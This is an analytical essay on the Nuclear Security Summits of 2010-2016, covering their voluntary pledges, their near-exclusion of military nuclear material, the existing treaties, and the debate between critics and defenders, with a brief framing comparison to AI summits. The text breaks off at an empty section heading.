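# Voluntary Pledges and the Exclusion of Military Nuclear Materials: Limits of the Nuclear Security Summits and the Comparison with AI Summits

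## What the summits were and which nuclear security rules already existed

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings of national leaders, in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, on keeping nuclear weapons material away from terrorists. Some 50 countries took part. Every pledge they made was voluntary, and almost all of their work concerned civilian material, although most of the world's bomb material lies outside civilian programmes. Critics and defenders still disagree about whether those two choices held the summits back or made them possible. Their disagreement is now also relevant to the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and also rely on voluntary pledges.

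The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material (cited in Kile, *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*). Nuclear security is distinct from nuclear safety, which deals with accidents such as meltdowns, and from disarmament, which deals with how many weapons states keep.

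### Why the material is the main obstacle

In practice, a nuclear explosive needs either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with under 5 per cent, uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors, mixed into spent fuel that is so radioactive that a thief could barely approach it. A chemical process called reprocessing separates the plutonium from the fuel, which makes it far easier to carry off.

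Both materials have military and civilian uses. HEU is used in warheads and naval reactors, but also in research reactors and to produce medical isotopes. Some countries turn civilian plutonium into fuel for power stations.

Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, argues in an essay for *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018), by Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, that the best time to stop nuclear terrorists is before they obtain HEU or plutonium. Making either material takes a large, expensive and technically demanding industry, which is generally thought to be beyond any terrorist group, but building a crude bomb from finished material is much easier. Unlike an army, which wants a compact, reliable weapon that its soldiers can handle safely and fit to a missile, terrorists could use a big, simple device in a truck or a boat. They would not need to test it and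 would worry less about their own safety while assembling it. Holgate says enough design information for such a device is already public.

A sceptic would question her view that the assembly is "not too difficult", since no group has ever done it. But the conclusion depends little on that view, because a group without HEU or plutonium cannot begin the assembly, however hard or easy it is.

The materials had also spread widely. Holgate writes that more than 50 countries once had some, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied HEU-fuelled research reactors to universities and research centres, and that security at many sites fell short of what experts now think necessary. There was also a black market. During the first summit, the president of Georgia disclosed that his security forces had seized weapons-grade uranium in a sting operation, according to Diehl and Humphrey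 in *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit*.

### The four summits

President Obama announced the first summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009, together with the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material in the world within four years. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* gives the sequence of summits. Delegations from 47 countries met in Washington on 12 and 13 April 2010, along with the heads of the UN, the IAEA and the European Union. Seoul hosted the second summit in March 2012, with six more countries and a wider agenda. The agenda now included radioactive sources (hospital and industrial materials that cannot produce a nuclear explosion but could be used in a "dirty bomb") and, a year after the Fukushima accident, the overlap between safety and security. The same 53 countries met in The Hague in March 2014. Russia did not attend the last summit,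 held in Washington on 31 March and 1 April 2016. The other 52 countries announced there that the process was ending "in this format", according to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016).

Officials did much of the work between the meetings. Each government appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who prepared its position and negotiated the texts. For the first summit, the White House invited countries from different regions, with and without nuclear weapons, and with nuclear industries of different sizes. It left out Iran, North Korea and Syria, which it considered in breach of their international obligations.

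The organisers deliberately kept the subject narrow. Diehl and Humphrey note that the 2010 documents do not mention the proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, a ban on producing more material for weapons, whose negotiation Pakistan opposed. No one tried to write a new treaty on nuclear security either. Turpen (2010) reports in *Global Lockdown* that American officials had already concluded that other countries did not want one. The stated aim on the Nuclear Security Summit website was the more modest one of giving existing institutions and agreements a push.

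### Communiqués, house gifts and gift baskets

Each summit ended with a communiqué that every participant had to accept. Because any of the roughly 50 governments could object, the wording stayed general, and Holgate, who negotiated it, writes of "several caveats and constraints". The first summit also produced the White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit*, a longer document with more detailed steps on matters such as regulation, reactor conversion and smuggling. The governments called it a "political commitment" and undertook to carry out its "applicable portions" voluntarily.

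A house gift was a pledge by one country, usually about its own conduct, that didn't require any other country's consent. In 2010, Ukraine announced that it would ship its HEU, roughly 107 kilograms, to Russia by the end of 2012. The Arms Control Association lists that removal among the accomplishments reported at Seoul. Other house gifts were less demanding, such as Norway's promise of $3.3 million over four years to the IAEA's nuclear security fund. Each government reported on its own progress at the following summit.

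The Seoul summit introduced "gift baskets", which were joint pledges on a single theme by whichever countries wanted to make them. Kile writes that they appealed to like-minded states because they could move ahead on an issue without waiting for all the other participants. In one of the first, 31 countries pledged to better protect sensitive nuclear information. In the best-known one, the 2014 Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation initiative, 35 countries promised to meet the intent of IAEA guidance and to host periodic outside reviews.

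### The rules outside the summits

When the summits began in 2010, governments already had six nuclear security measures, each of which does something the others do not: a treaty on physical protection, an amendment to it that was not yet in force, a treaty on nuclear terrorism, a Security Council resolution, a set of technical recommendations and a review service.

The oldest of the treaties is the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (CPPNM), which opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987. It contains fairly concrete protection rules, but only for civilian material in international transport. An annex sorts material into three categories. Category I shipments, the most sensitive, must travel under constant surveillance by escorts in close contact with a response force. If a shipment is stored along the way, it must be kept behind a physical barrier, under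 guard, with access only for people whose trustworthiness has been checked. For material that stays within a country, the original treaty requires parties to punish nuclear theft and help each other recover stolen material, but it sets no level of protection for domestic reactors or storage sites.

The 2005 Amendment fills that gap for civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport, and adds protection of civilian facilities against sabotage. It leaves much to each government's discretion. In the text that Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2009), each party must run an "appropriate" protection regime, and responsibility for that regime "rests entirely with that State". Each party must also apply twelve principles, including an adequately resourced regulator, several layers of defence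 and rehearsed contingency plans, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One principle calls for inspections, which the state carries out itself. No party has to hand over information that would jeopardise its security. Collective scrutiny consists of a conference of the parties, five years after entry into force, to review how the treaty is working.

Turpen calls the Amendment's standards "largely discretionary", which seems fair given this wording. In another essay in the volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, the retired ambassador Kees Nederlof sees more value in the principles. They come from an earlier edition of the IAEA's technical recommendations, so they link the treaty to more detailed guidance, although that guidance remains optional.

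The Amendment does not apply to material "used or retained for military purposes", or to any facility that contains such material. The preamble notes an understanding that states already protect this material stringently and will continue to do so. The Amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the treaty's members and entered into force on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit, so the 1980 physical protection treaty was still in force without the Amendment at all four summits.

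The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (ICSANT), in force since 2007, is mainly a criminal-law treaty. Parties must make it an offence to possess radioactive material with intent to kill or cause serious damage, and must prosecute or extradite suspects. The definitions in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2014) are not limited to peaceful uses. The treaty would therefore cover someone who took plutonium from a weapons plant to build a bomb, unless the case was confined to one country and involved only its nationals. It largely excludes the official activities of armed forces. Parties promise only to make "every effort to adopt appropriate measures" to protect material, taking the IAEA's recommendations into account.

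The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) has the widest reach. It requires all states to maintain "appropriate effective" measures to account for, secure and physically protect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, identifies it in *International Policy Responses and Future Prospects* as the only legally binding instrument that requires security for nuclear weapons and their materials wherever they are and whatever their use. The Council never defined "appropriate effective", however. A committee collects governments' reports about themselves but lacks the resources to monitor what they do. In 2010, 29 countries had still not submitted a report.

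The technical detail is in the IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection, known as INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 (the fifth revision of information circular 225). They are voluntary and cover civilian material. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Seoul Communiqué* (2012), leaders promised to "strive to use" them.

A government can ask the IAEA for a mission of its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The visiting experts examine the country's laws and regulations and assess whether its system is consistent with the treaties and with IAEA guidance. The information they gather stays confidential. By March 2014 the service had carried out 62 missions in 40 countries, according to the communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2014) in The Hague. The 2010 Work Plan describes these missions as reviews of civilian material and facilities.

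Supplier countries also provide an outside check through trade. The United States sends assessors to countries with which it has nuclear cooperation agreements to see whether sites that receive American material protect it adequately, and NTI notes that most big suppliers set baseline security conditions for their partners. These requirements are bilateral terms of sale rather than general rules.

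The table puts the same four questions to each instrument, with the summit communiqués at the bottom for comparison.

| Instrument | Is it legally binding? | Does it state a specific standard? | Does anyone outside the state check? | Does it cover military materials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPNM (1980) | Yes | Only for international transport | No | No |
| 2005 Amendment to the CPPNM | Yes, since May 2016 | No, general principles | No, only a review conference | No |
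| ICSANT (2005) | Yes | No | No | In part: crimes that involve them |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Yes, for all states | No, "appropriate effective" measures | No, states report on themselves | Yes |
| INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 (2011) | No | Yes | No | No |
| IPPAS missions | No | Uses IAEA guidance | Yes, if the state invites them | No |
| Summit communiqués (2010–2016) | No | No | No | Yes, in general terms |

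No row in the table has four yeses. For civilian material, a willing government can come close by combining rows: the Amendment supplies the legal duty, INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 the standard, and an IPPAS mission the outside review. Combining rows doesn't work for a warhead depot or a store of naval fuel, where the general duty to protect comes from Resolution 1540. Kile finds no specific international standards or guidelines on how to carry out that duty.

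### What the communiqués say about military materials

The leaders did mention weapons material in writing at all four summits. In the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), they reaffirmed states' responsibility to keep all nuclear materials secure, "which includes nuclear materials used in nuclear weapons". They repeated the phrase almost unchanged in Seoul, and in 2014 and 2016 they added that the responsibility holds "at all times". Even this took some negotiating, and Holgate lists whether weapons material was included among the "perennial" difficulties of the talks.

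The phrase comes with caveats. In 2010 the governments agreed to work on their existing commitments "consistent with national laws, policies and procedures", and described their efforts as voluntary. At Seoul they encouraged each other to remove material from facilities that no longer used it, where this was "consistent with national security considerations". In The Hague they listed steps a state might take to show that its security was effective, "while protecting sensitive information". In 2016 they adopted action plans for international organisations "on a voluntary basis and consistent with national laws". Most of these caveats apply to what states would do, not to the responsibility itself. A government could therefore accept the sentence about weapons material in full and still decide for itself what, if anything, to do about it.

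The summit pledges contained very little on military material. In 2016, NTI found that none of the eight participants with nuclear weapons had made a specific summit commitment to strengthen the security of non-civilian material. On the second day of the 2010 summit, Russia and the United States did announce that they were reviving an agreement under which each would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, mainly by turning it into reactor fuel. But this was a decade-old bilateral deal that covered surplus plutonium and set no terms for how either country guarded the rest.

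The dispute over the summits is about two features of this design. The first is that it was voluntary. Governments chose their own pledges, reported on their own progress and admitted outside reviewers only if they wished to. The second is that leaders left military materials almost entirely out of their pledges, though they acknowledged these materials in a sentence of each communiqué.

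## The case that voluntary pledges were too weak

Most of the people who made this case supported the summits. These former ambassadors, lawyers and policy researchers credited the meetings with real progress but worried about what would remain once presidents stopped attending. About a week after the 2014 summit, Kenneth Luongo, president of the Partnership for Global Security, a policy group in Washington, asked whether the process would raise "the price of doing business" for countries with nuclear facilities, or leave many useful results that "haven't really changed the outcome of the game" (Schneider and Fletcher, 2014, *2014 Nuke Security Summit Paves Way for Future Regime*).

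Alongside the summits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held its Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities with senior officials from 29 countries, outside experts, industry representatives and people from the IAEA. According to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016), the participants agreed that the existing "patchwork" of initiatives and voluntary mechanisms was inadequate to the threat. They wanted a system that covered all weapons-usable material, applied international standards, gave other countries grounds for confidence and kept stocks small.

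### Legal duty, minimum standard, outside check

Calling the pledges "too weak" can mean that states had no legal duty to keep them, that nobody had agreed on a specific minimum level of protection, or that outsiders had no right to inspect. Critics often made all three complaints together, but a government could fix any one without fixing the others.

The 2005 Amendment to the physical protection treaty creates legal duties without specific standards or outside checks. Bowen, Cottee and colleagues (2016) note in *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* that the original treaty also lacked any mechanism for verifying that parties met its standards. One of the treaty's more concrete duties is to share information about the national laws that put it into effect, but Herbach (2014), a lecturer in international law at Utrecht University, writes in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative* that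 very few parties had done so. He favours more binding law, but his example suggests that states can neglect an unchecked legal duty about as easily as a pledge.

A standard can also exist without being legally binding, as the IAEA's voluntary recommendations in INFCIRC/225/Rev.5 show. But Malin and Roth (2016), in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, judge that the summits never produced agreement on "a meaningful minimum global standard". They mean a level of protection that every site holding bomb material should meet, whoever runs it.

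Outside review doesn't need a treaty either. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry safety body, can't force its members to accept reviews, but it has created an expectation that each will undergo one every three years. The example comes from *Preventing Weak Links in Nuclear Security* (2014), the Stanley Foundation's report on a workshop of the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group, whose members wanted stronger international rules. The report suggests that the IAEA could offer its advisory missions to every state instead of waiting for invitations. Governments that didn't want a mission would then have to decline it, which is more awkward than never requesting one.

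The experts objected that the host government decides what these IPPAS missions examine and can reject individual inspectors. They also objected that the findings are confidential, so other countries learn little from them. Choubey's *From Sprint to Marathon* describes a mission as covering the country's legal and regulatory system and at least one facility, which the host selects. A government can therefore keep its worst site out of view. Brill and Bernhard's *A Convention on Nuclear Security* (2015) adds that the host is not obliged to act on the findings.

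On that last point, Bart Dal, a former Dutch official who had served on IPPAS teams, told a reporter for the Arms Control Association's *States Commit to Nuclear Rules at Summit* (2014) that there was no example of a country failing to follow up the recommendations. His account is encouraging because he had seen missions from the inside, but outsiders can't check it against the confidential reports. The governments that invite inspectors are also probably the ones most inclined to listen to them, and his account doesn't cover countries that never invite any.

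The critics proposed different remedies. Brill and Bernhard wanted a treaty. NTI wanted every state with nuclear materials or facilities to host regular IAEA reviews, including follow-up missions, and to publish the results with sensitive details removed. Choubey wanted common standards and mutual accountability, and thought neither required a new treaty.

### What the 2014 initiative committed its members to

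The Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation initiative is the best test of how much a voluntary pledge could require, because no other summit pledge required as much of a country's whole security system. The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, which hosted the first three summits, sponsored it in The Hague. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, called it the "closest thing we have to international standards for nuclear security". The IAEA later circulated it as INFCIRC/869.

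The initiative created no legal duty. Herbach points out that its introductory text explicitly leaves the IAEA's guidance non-binding. It is unclear whether the four commitments supplied a standard or a check.

In the first, states "subscribe to" the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fundamentals, which set out twelve essential elements of a national system, including a legal framework, a clear division of responsibilities, an assessment of threats and a plan for responding to an incident. Herbach reads "subscribe" to mean that a state accepts the principles as an integral part of its own system. Even on that reading, the principles are too general to settle what a particular plutonium store needs. A government that already has a nuclear law and a regulator could cite both and claim to comply.

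Members also undertake to "meet the intent of" INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, two companion documents on radioactive material and on material out of regulatory control, and a code of conduct on radioactive sources. These detailed recommendations are the closest the initiative comes to a minimum standard. But as Herbach summarises it, the purpose of these documents is to help states build a comprehensive, appropriate and effective system, so a state can meet their intent by pursuing that aim, without adopting any particular measure. Herbach found it difficult to say exactly what the phrase required. He concluded that, on the most basic reading, a state could claim success if it considered its own system sufficient. He urged members to apply the specific provisions as far as possible, but the text does not oblige them to do so.

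The pledge commits states to realise the objectives "including through" national regulations "and other government measures", so regulation is one of the available methods, and each government decides which recommendations to turn into rules. Some accounts at the time made the pledge sound firmer, such as World Nuclear News' *Continuous improvement for nuclear security*, which described a commitment to embed the recommendations in national regulations and so make them binding inside each country. The Stanley Foundation's report makes a reasonable case for such latitude, arguing for judging performance over prescribing identical measures everywhere, so that each country can find solutions that suit its own culture. But the same report says that this approach still needs minimum benchmarks, and the initiative has none.

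The third commitment is to conduct self-assessments, host peer reviews "periodically" and act on the recommendations. Herbach considers hosting reviews one of the most easily measured parts of the initiative, and it is the part closest to a required outside check. "Periodically" must mean more than once, and Herbach infers from the promise to act on recommendations that members should invite regular follow-up missions to check whether they have done so. But the text sets no interval, so a government that hosted its last mission ten years ago could still say that it plans to host another.

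The text also leaves the type of review open. It mentions IPPAS only as an example, so the IAEA's broader and less technical advisory missions would also count. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence*, which advises governments on how to carry out the initiative, accepts bilateral and even national reviews. The commitment does not specify which facilities reviewers should see or what a state should publish afterwards. The White House's summary, *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, refers to "accepting voluntary peer reviews".

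The IAEA's capacity also limited how often "periodically" could be. The Stanley Foundation's report estimated that the agency could run about ten IPPAS missions a year, at roughly €50,000 each. At that rate, one mission for each of the 35 original members would have taken three and a half years, even if the agency served no other countries.

Finally, members must ensure that the managers and staff responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent", but it is not specified to whom they should demonstrate this. Herbach suggests that governments could make professional certification a condition of a facility's licence, which would give the phrase some force, but a government could also decide that its existing training was enough. The four commitments are followed by a list of 14 optional actions, which Herbach thinks looks tacked on. Members state an intention to take at least one,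 and the options range from lending experts to IAEA missions, which had too few, to improving cooperation with nearby states.

A reluctant government could exploit this freedom. It could announce that its nuclear law already reflects the IAEA's fundamentals, then compare its regulations with INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, pass over the most expensive recommendations, and decide that the rest serve the same purpose. After writing and filing a self-assessment, it could invite an IPPAS team to its best-guarded reactor, carry out the cheaper suggestions, and promise another invitation later. It could also send some managers on a course and make a small payment to the IAEA's nuclear security fund. At the next summit, it would report that it had implemented the initiative. Ignoring the expensive suggestions would stretch its promise to act on recommendations, but other governments could not prove this without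 the IPPAS report, which they would not have.

Within months of the summit, Herbach warned that the general language might let states declare their commitments fulfilled after "only modest steps". A later summit document, the 2016 *Joint Statement on Certified Training*, supports his reading. It describes the initiative's aim as having members meet the intent of the guidance "at their own discretion".

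A willing government could close much of the gap by itself. NTI's guide suggests publishing nuclear security laws, a report on how they meet or exceed the IAEA's recommendations, the main findings of peer reviews, and regular updates on what the state has done about them. The Netherlands had already done much of this. According to Choubey, it had put all its facilities through regular peer review, published the report without the appendix on individual sites, and summarised the recommendations and its responses. Other members could do the same but were not required to.

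Herbach still thought the initiative went further than any previous pledge in committing states to apply international guidance at home and accept outside review. A member that refused all reviews for long enough would plainly be breaking its commitment. Most governments had made no such commitment before 2014.

### Who signed and who did not

Of the 53 countries in the summit process, 35 joined the initiative in March 2014, including four with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Jordan joined in November 2015, and China and India joined around the 2016 summit, bringing the total to 38. Malin and Roth consider the addition of China and India an important gain because neither had previously been open to such initiatives. Russia and Pakistan did not join.

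Luongo believed that the list of names was useful in itself. He said it gave observers a "photo negative" of who was serious, since absentees would have to explain themselves or let others draw conclusions. Choubey reports that some absentees, namely Argentina, India and Russia, objected to group pledges on principle, in defence of the summits' practice of deciding by consensus. She suspected that they were using the principle to avoid commitments. India signed two years later, which suggests that its objection was at least negotiable.

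Refusing to sign was not clear evidence of a weaker commitment, though. Russia, which refused, stated in its 2014 progress report that it protected all its nuclear materials at least at the levels recommended in INFCIRC/225/Rev.5. On paper this is a stronger claim than "meeting the intent", and outsiders could check it no less easily than they could check the claims of most members. Herbach counted eight members that had not joined the 2005 Amendment, the binding treaty on the same subject. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and South Korea, two of the initiative's three sponsors, had yet to complete ratification. Critics could take this as a sign that signing the pledge required little of governments, but it also suggests that governments could sign a pledge much faster than they could ratify a treaty.

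### Uneven protection and easy gains

Malin and Roth argue that large differences between countries remained after six years of attention from heads of government, which should have reduced them if pledges were enough. Their most concrete evidence is that at least six countries still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities in 2016: Argentina, Brazil, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden.

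Half of the countries on that list, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, had joined the 2014 initiative, and the Netherlands had helped to launch it. A country could be a founding member and a model of openness about its peer reviews, and still lack a measure that Malin and Roth regard as basic. This is good evidence that the initiative set no common minimum standard.

The list of countries without armed guards is weaker evidence that terrorists could have obtained a bomb's worth of material. Sweden had already given up its weapons-usable material by the 2014 summit, according to Choubey, and Malin and Roth report that Argentina had eliminated the last of its HEU by 2016. Guards in those two countries would mainly have protected reactors against sabotage, a serious but different danger. The presence or absence of armed guards also doesn't show how quickly armed police would arrive or how well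 a site can detect an insider. Malin and Roth offer the list only as "one indication" of inconsistency, and it supports little more than that.

They also write that in many countries, workers, managers and even national leaders still dismissed nuclear theft or sabotage as remote or implausible, and that many organisations handling weapons or bomb material had no programme for strengthening their security culture. These claims about attitudes are harder to verify than a count of guards, but they matter more to the argument about voluntary pledges, because a government that doesn't believe in the threat has little reason to volunteer for expensive measures.

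Malin and Roth's most quoted charge is that the summits, in the interest of cooperation, often went for "low-hanging fruit" and neglected harder discussions. Their best example is plutonium. Participants did much to remove civilian HEU, but they could not agree, even in principle, to stop or reverse the build-up of separated plutonium. In 2014 they encouraged each other to keep stocks to the minimum "consistent with national requirements". Choubey notes that, read literally, this would let a country with a civilian plutonium programme change nothing. Hundreds of kilograms of HEU also remained in Belarus and South Africa, where Malin and Roth saw political obstacles to removing it.

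The format encouraged this pattern, because a government that writes its own pledge will tend to offer what it already wanted to do, or what another country will help pay for. Brill and Bernhard make the same complaint about voluntary initiatives in general, under which states "do only what they wish". A binding process might not have done better on plutonium, because the governments that blocked a political statement on the subject would also have had seats at the treaty negotiations.

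### The proposed convention on nuclear security

The most developed alternative to the pledges came from the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group, some of whose members began drafting a treaty in 2013. On 24 March 2015, Seoul's Asan Institute for Policy Studies (2015), Luongo's Partnership for Global Security and the Stanley Foundation presented their draft in Washington as the International Convention on Nuclear Security. Three of the drafters spoke: Kenneth Brill and John Bernhard, former American and Danish ambassadors to the IAEA, and Chang-Hoon Shin of the Asan Institute.

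They had in mind a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties, creates a regular meeting of its parties and leaves them to add detail later, as the UN climate convention does. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which subjects national safety systems to international review, was a closer precedent. Shin, in *Creating a Nuclear Security Framework Convention*, asked why governments had accepted a comprehensive treaty on safety but not on security, when both are the responsibility of individual states. Brill and Bernhard called the difference illogical, since terrorists could cause the same kind of disaster as an accident. But there is some logic to it, because publishing a security fault may help a thief as well as other operators, whereas publishing a safety fault helps other operators avoid it. The drafters tried to address this risk by requiring review procedures that would keep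 sensitive information confidential.

The draft treaty that Brill and Bernhard describe would have made the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fundamentals legally binding through an annex. IAEA member states had negotiated that text, and the agency's governing bodies had endorsed it in 2012, so the drafters could argue that governments had already accepted the content. States would have reported regularly on how they carried out their responsibilities. A conference of the parties would have reviewed the reports, looked for gaps in the wider system and adopted additional agreements, called protocols, to fill them. The conference would have met within 18 months of the treaty's entry into force and then at least every three years, with the IAEA as secretariat. The treaty would have applied to all civilian material and, "to the extent possible", to non-civilian material.

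The drafters considered attaching the existing treaties to the new one, so that all the rules would be in one place. They decided against it because some states had joined only some of those treaties, and working out which obligations applied to each state might have discouraged countries from joining. They set the threshold for entry into force at 22 ratifications and hoped to reach it by 2020.

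Of the three complaints, the draft best addressed the one about legal duty. It would also have made outside scrutiny routine, although the scrutiny would have started from states' own reports, and the parties would have decided later how searching to make it. The draft offered little at first toward a specific minimum standard. The Fundamentals are the same general principles that members of the 2014 initiative subscribed to, and making them binding would not have made them more precise. Later protocols would have had to set any firmer minimum. Shin had said openly during the drafting that the main purpose was to make peer review regular, not to create new obligations.

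Some people said that governments should first carry out their existing agreements. Brill and Bernhard replied that even full compliance would not close the gaps, because those agreements did not address them. Others thought a new treaty impractical. The ambassadors pointed to the ozone agreements, which a fairly small group of committed states negotiated and almost every country later joined. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that every country must join a treaty from the start. It is less helpful on secrecy, because phasing out a refrigerant does not require a country to let foreigners judge how well it guards its bomb material. Russia and Pakistan, which would not sign a non-binding pledge, were also unlikely to join a binding treaty early.

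In *Shaping the Future*, the ambassadors Brill and Bernhard (2024) ask for less than they had before. They propose country reports and working meetings between the review conferences of the amended physical protection treaty, and observe that its parties are still not obliged to seek an IAEA assessment.

Other critics had already conceded that the timing was wrong. Herbach wanted a comprehensive basis in international law, but he called the 2014 initiative "highly important" as long as states lacked the motivation to take further binding steps. Malin and Roth, two of the summits' best-known critics, wrote in June 2016 that legally binding standards were "unfortunately out of reach for the present". They proposed instead that a group of like-minded states voluntarily pledge to protect all their stocks, including military ones, under requirements exact enough that others could tell when a government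 had broken its pledge. These included well-equipped guards on site, accounting systems that could detect and locate any theft, independent regulators with powers of enforcement, and realistic exercises against mock attackers. Other countries could join later.

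## The case that voluntary pledges achieved more than a treaty would have

Defenders of the summits agree with critics that governments chose their own pledges and that nobody could enforce them. But they argue that a stricter process would have produced less, because many governments would do things for nuclear security voluntarily that they would never accept as an obligation. Holgate, the American sherpa at the summits, makes this argument. Many of the figures supporting it come from a 2018 volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, which the Arms Control Association published with the Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Both groups wanted the summits to succeed, so their figures need the same checking as a government's.

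### How a summit put pressure on governments

By 2009 the United States and others had spent almost two decades helping countries remove, consolidate and guard bomb material. According to Holgate, much of the remaining work, such as shutting down facilities or moving away from established technologies, was hard, sometimes expensive, and needed political will at the highest level. A research institute that likes its HEU-fuelled reactor has little reason to give it up, and officials who want it to may lack the authority to insist.

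A summit gave that official a deadline. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) report in *The Nuclear Security Summit* that the host encouraged each leader to bring a specific action to announce. The leader or a senior official then made the pledge in front of other leaders and the press, which is why Cann and colleagues call the pledges "politically binding" although they had no legal force. Two years later the same governments met again and were implicitly expected to describe their progress. No leader wanted to look weak on security in front of the others. In its 2016 fact sheet on the summits, the White House called this a "forcing effect" and said that some of the progress would almost certainly not have happened without it.

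Gift baskets let willing governments make joint pledges without consensus among all participants. Any country could propose one, and the only real requirement was that others sign it. Some had as few as three signatories. According to Cann and colleagues, about 80 per cent of participants joined at least one in 2012 and nearly 90 per cent in 2014. By early 2016, five countries, including China, India and Azerbaijan, had still not signed any. Malin and Roth found that at the last summit only Gabon, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia joined none.

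Naomi Egel, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* (2016) that voluntary pledges were a better model than seeking the minimum every country would accept. She pointed out that the 2015 Paris climate conference had used the same approach when it asked each country to set its own contribution. But she was unsure whether such pledges would keep getting more ambitious or would mainly help where easy steps remained. The climate comparison is also awkward for defenders of the summits because, as Cann and colleagues note, the Paris pledges came with a detailed system for monitoring and reporting, and the summit pledges did not.

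Governments rejected a common reporting form that organisers proposed before the Seoul summit, and some objected to reporting on non-binding pledges at all. Even so, at least 49 countries submitted a progress report at each of the last three summits. Before 2010, a government's regular reporting on nuclear security consisted mostly of submissions to the Resolution 1540 committee and perhaps a paragraph in its annual speech at the IAEA. Holgate sees a change of attitude in this, and believes the summits began to weaken the idea that nuclear security is purely a sovereign matter. She believes they also made it easier to argue that a country's neighbours, allies and rivals have a legitimate interest in how well it guards its material.

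### What the counts of pledges measure

Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935 commitments by the 53 participating countries. Each country made between 8 and 30, with an average of 18. The researchers worked mainly from the governments' own progress reports and added material from IAEA conferences and reports. They sorted the commitments into five categories of their own and left out anything a country had completed before the summits began. They sent each draft profile to the country's embassy in Washington. The embassies could confirm details and suggest additions, but the researchers decided what to include.

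The White House fact sheet gives a much smaller total of about 350 national commitments, with over 260 from the first three summits and nearly 90 more from 2016. A graphic in the 2018 volume shows a similar total, with more than 70 national commitments at one summit and more than 100 at each of the other three. The figure of 935 must therefore include something broader, probably the separate actions in the country profiles. Argentina's profile, for example, lists the disposal of its HEU, which did reduce the danger, but also lists adding nuclear security to some graduate courses and hosting the first sherpa meeting for the Seoul summit. A total that gives each of these actions the same weight measures how active countries were, but is a poor measure of how much safer the material became.

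The claims about completion have a similar weakness. Cann and colleagues report that by the Seoul summit, governments had fulfilled more than 90 per cent of the 60 house gifts from 2010. The White House claimed in 2016 that participants had implemented over three quarters of the 260 pledges from the first three summits. It did not identify the others, which could have been as many as 65, or explain how it decided that a pledge was complete. The evidence came largely from governments that had written their own pledges, so one would expect a high completion rate whether the pledges were ambitious or easy. For joint pledges, Kutchesfahani and colleagues recorded who had signed but did not try to assess who had carried them out.

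What states did is more informative than how many promises they made. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that more than two dozen states requested or received IPPAS missions during the summit years, that nearly three dozen updated their laws or regulations, and that at least eight participants eliminated their weapons-usable material.

An Asian official quoted in *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* (Davenport, 2016) said the summits had turned IPPAS from something "for states with security concerns" into "an accepted best practice". The range of countries that requested missions supports this, since it includes China, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. But missions became only slightly more frequent. According to the regional figures in the 2018 volume, the IAEA carried out 27 missions from 2010 to 2016, about four a year, compared with 48 in the previous fourteen years,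 about three and a half a year.

The removals of material are better evidence, though defenders sometimes overstate them. Holgate writes that 22 countries now have weapons-usable material, "down from 50", but the figure of 50 dates from well before the summits. Davenport puts the number at 32 when the summits began, so it fell by ten during the summit years. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list eleven countries that became free of HEU between the first summit and the last, but four of them, Austria, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan, never attended.

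Some of the removals would also have happened anyway. Governments could count actions they had "recently completed" as house gifts, and Cann and colleagues write that the summits accelerated long-standing removal goals. Acceleration can matter a great deal, even if a critic may see the summits as a stage for announcing old plans. Ukraine finished shipping out its HEU, enough for four bombs by the White House's estimate, in March 2012. Russia seized Crimea two years later. If the shipment had been delayed that long, the material would have been in a country at war, and it is hard to see who would have moved it.

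### Did the summits bring the Amendment into force?

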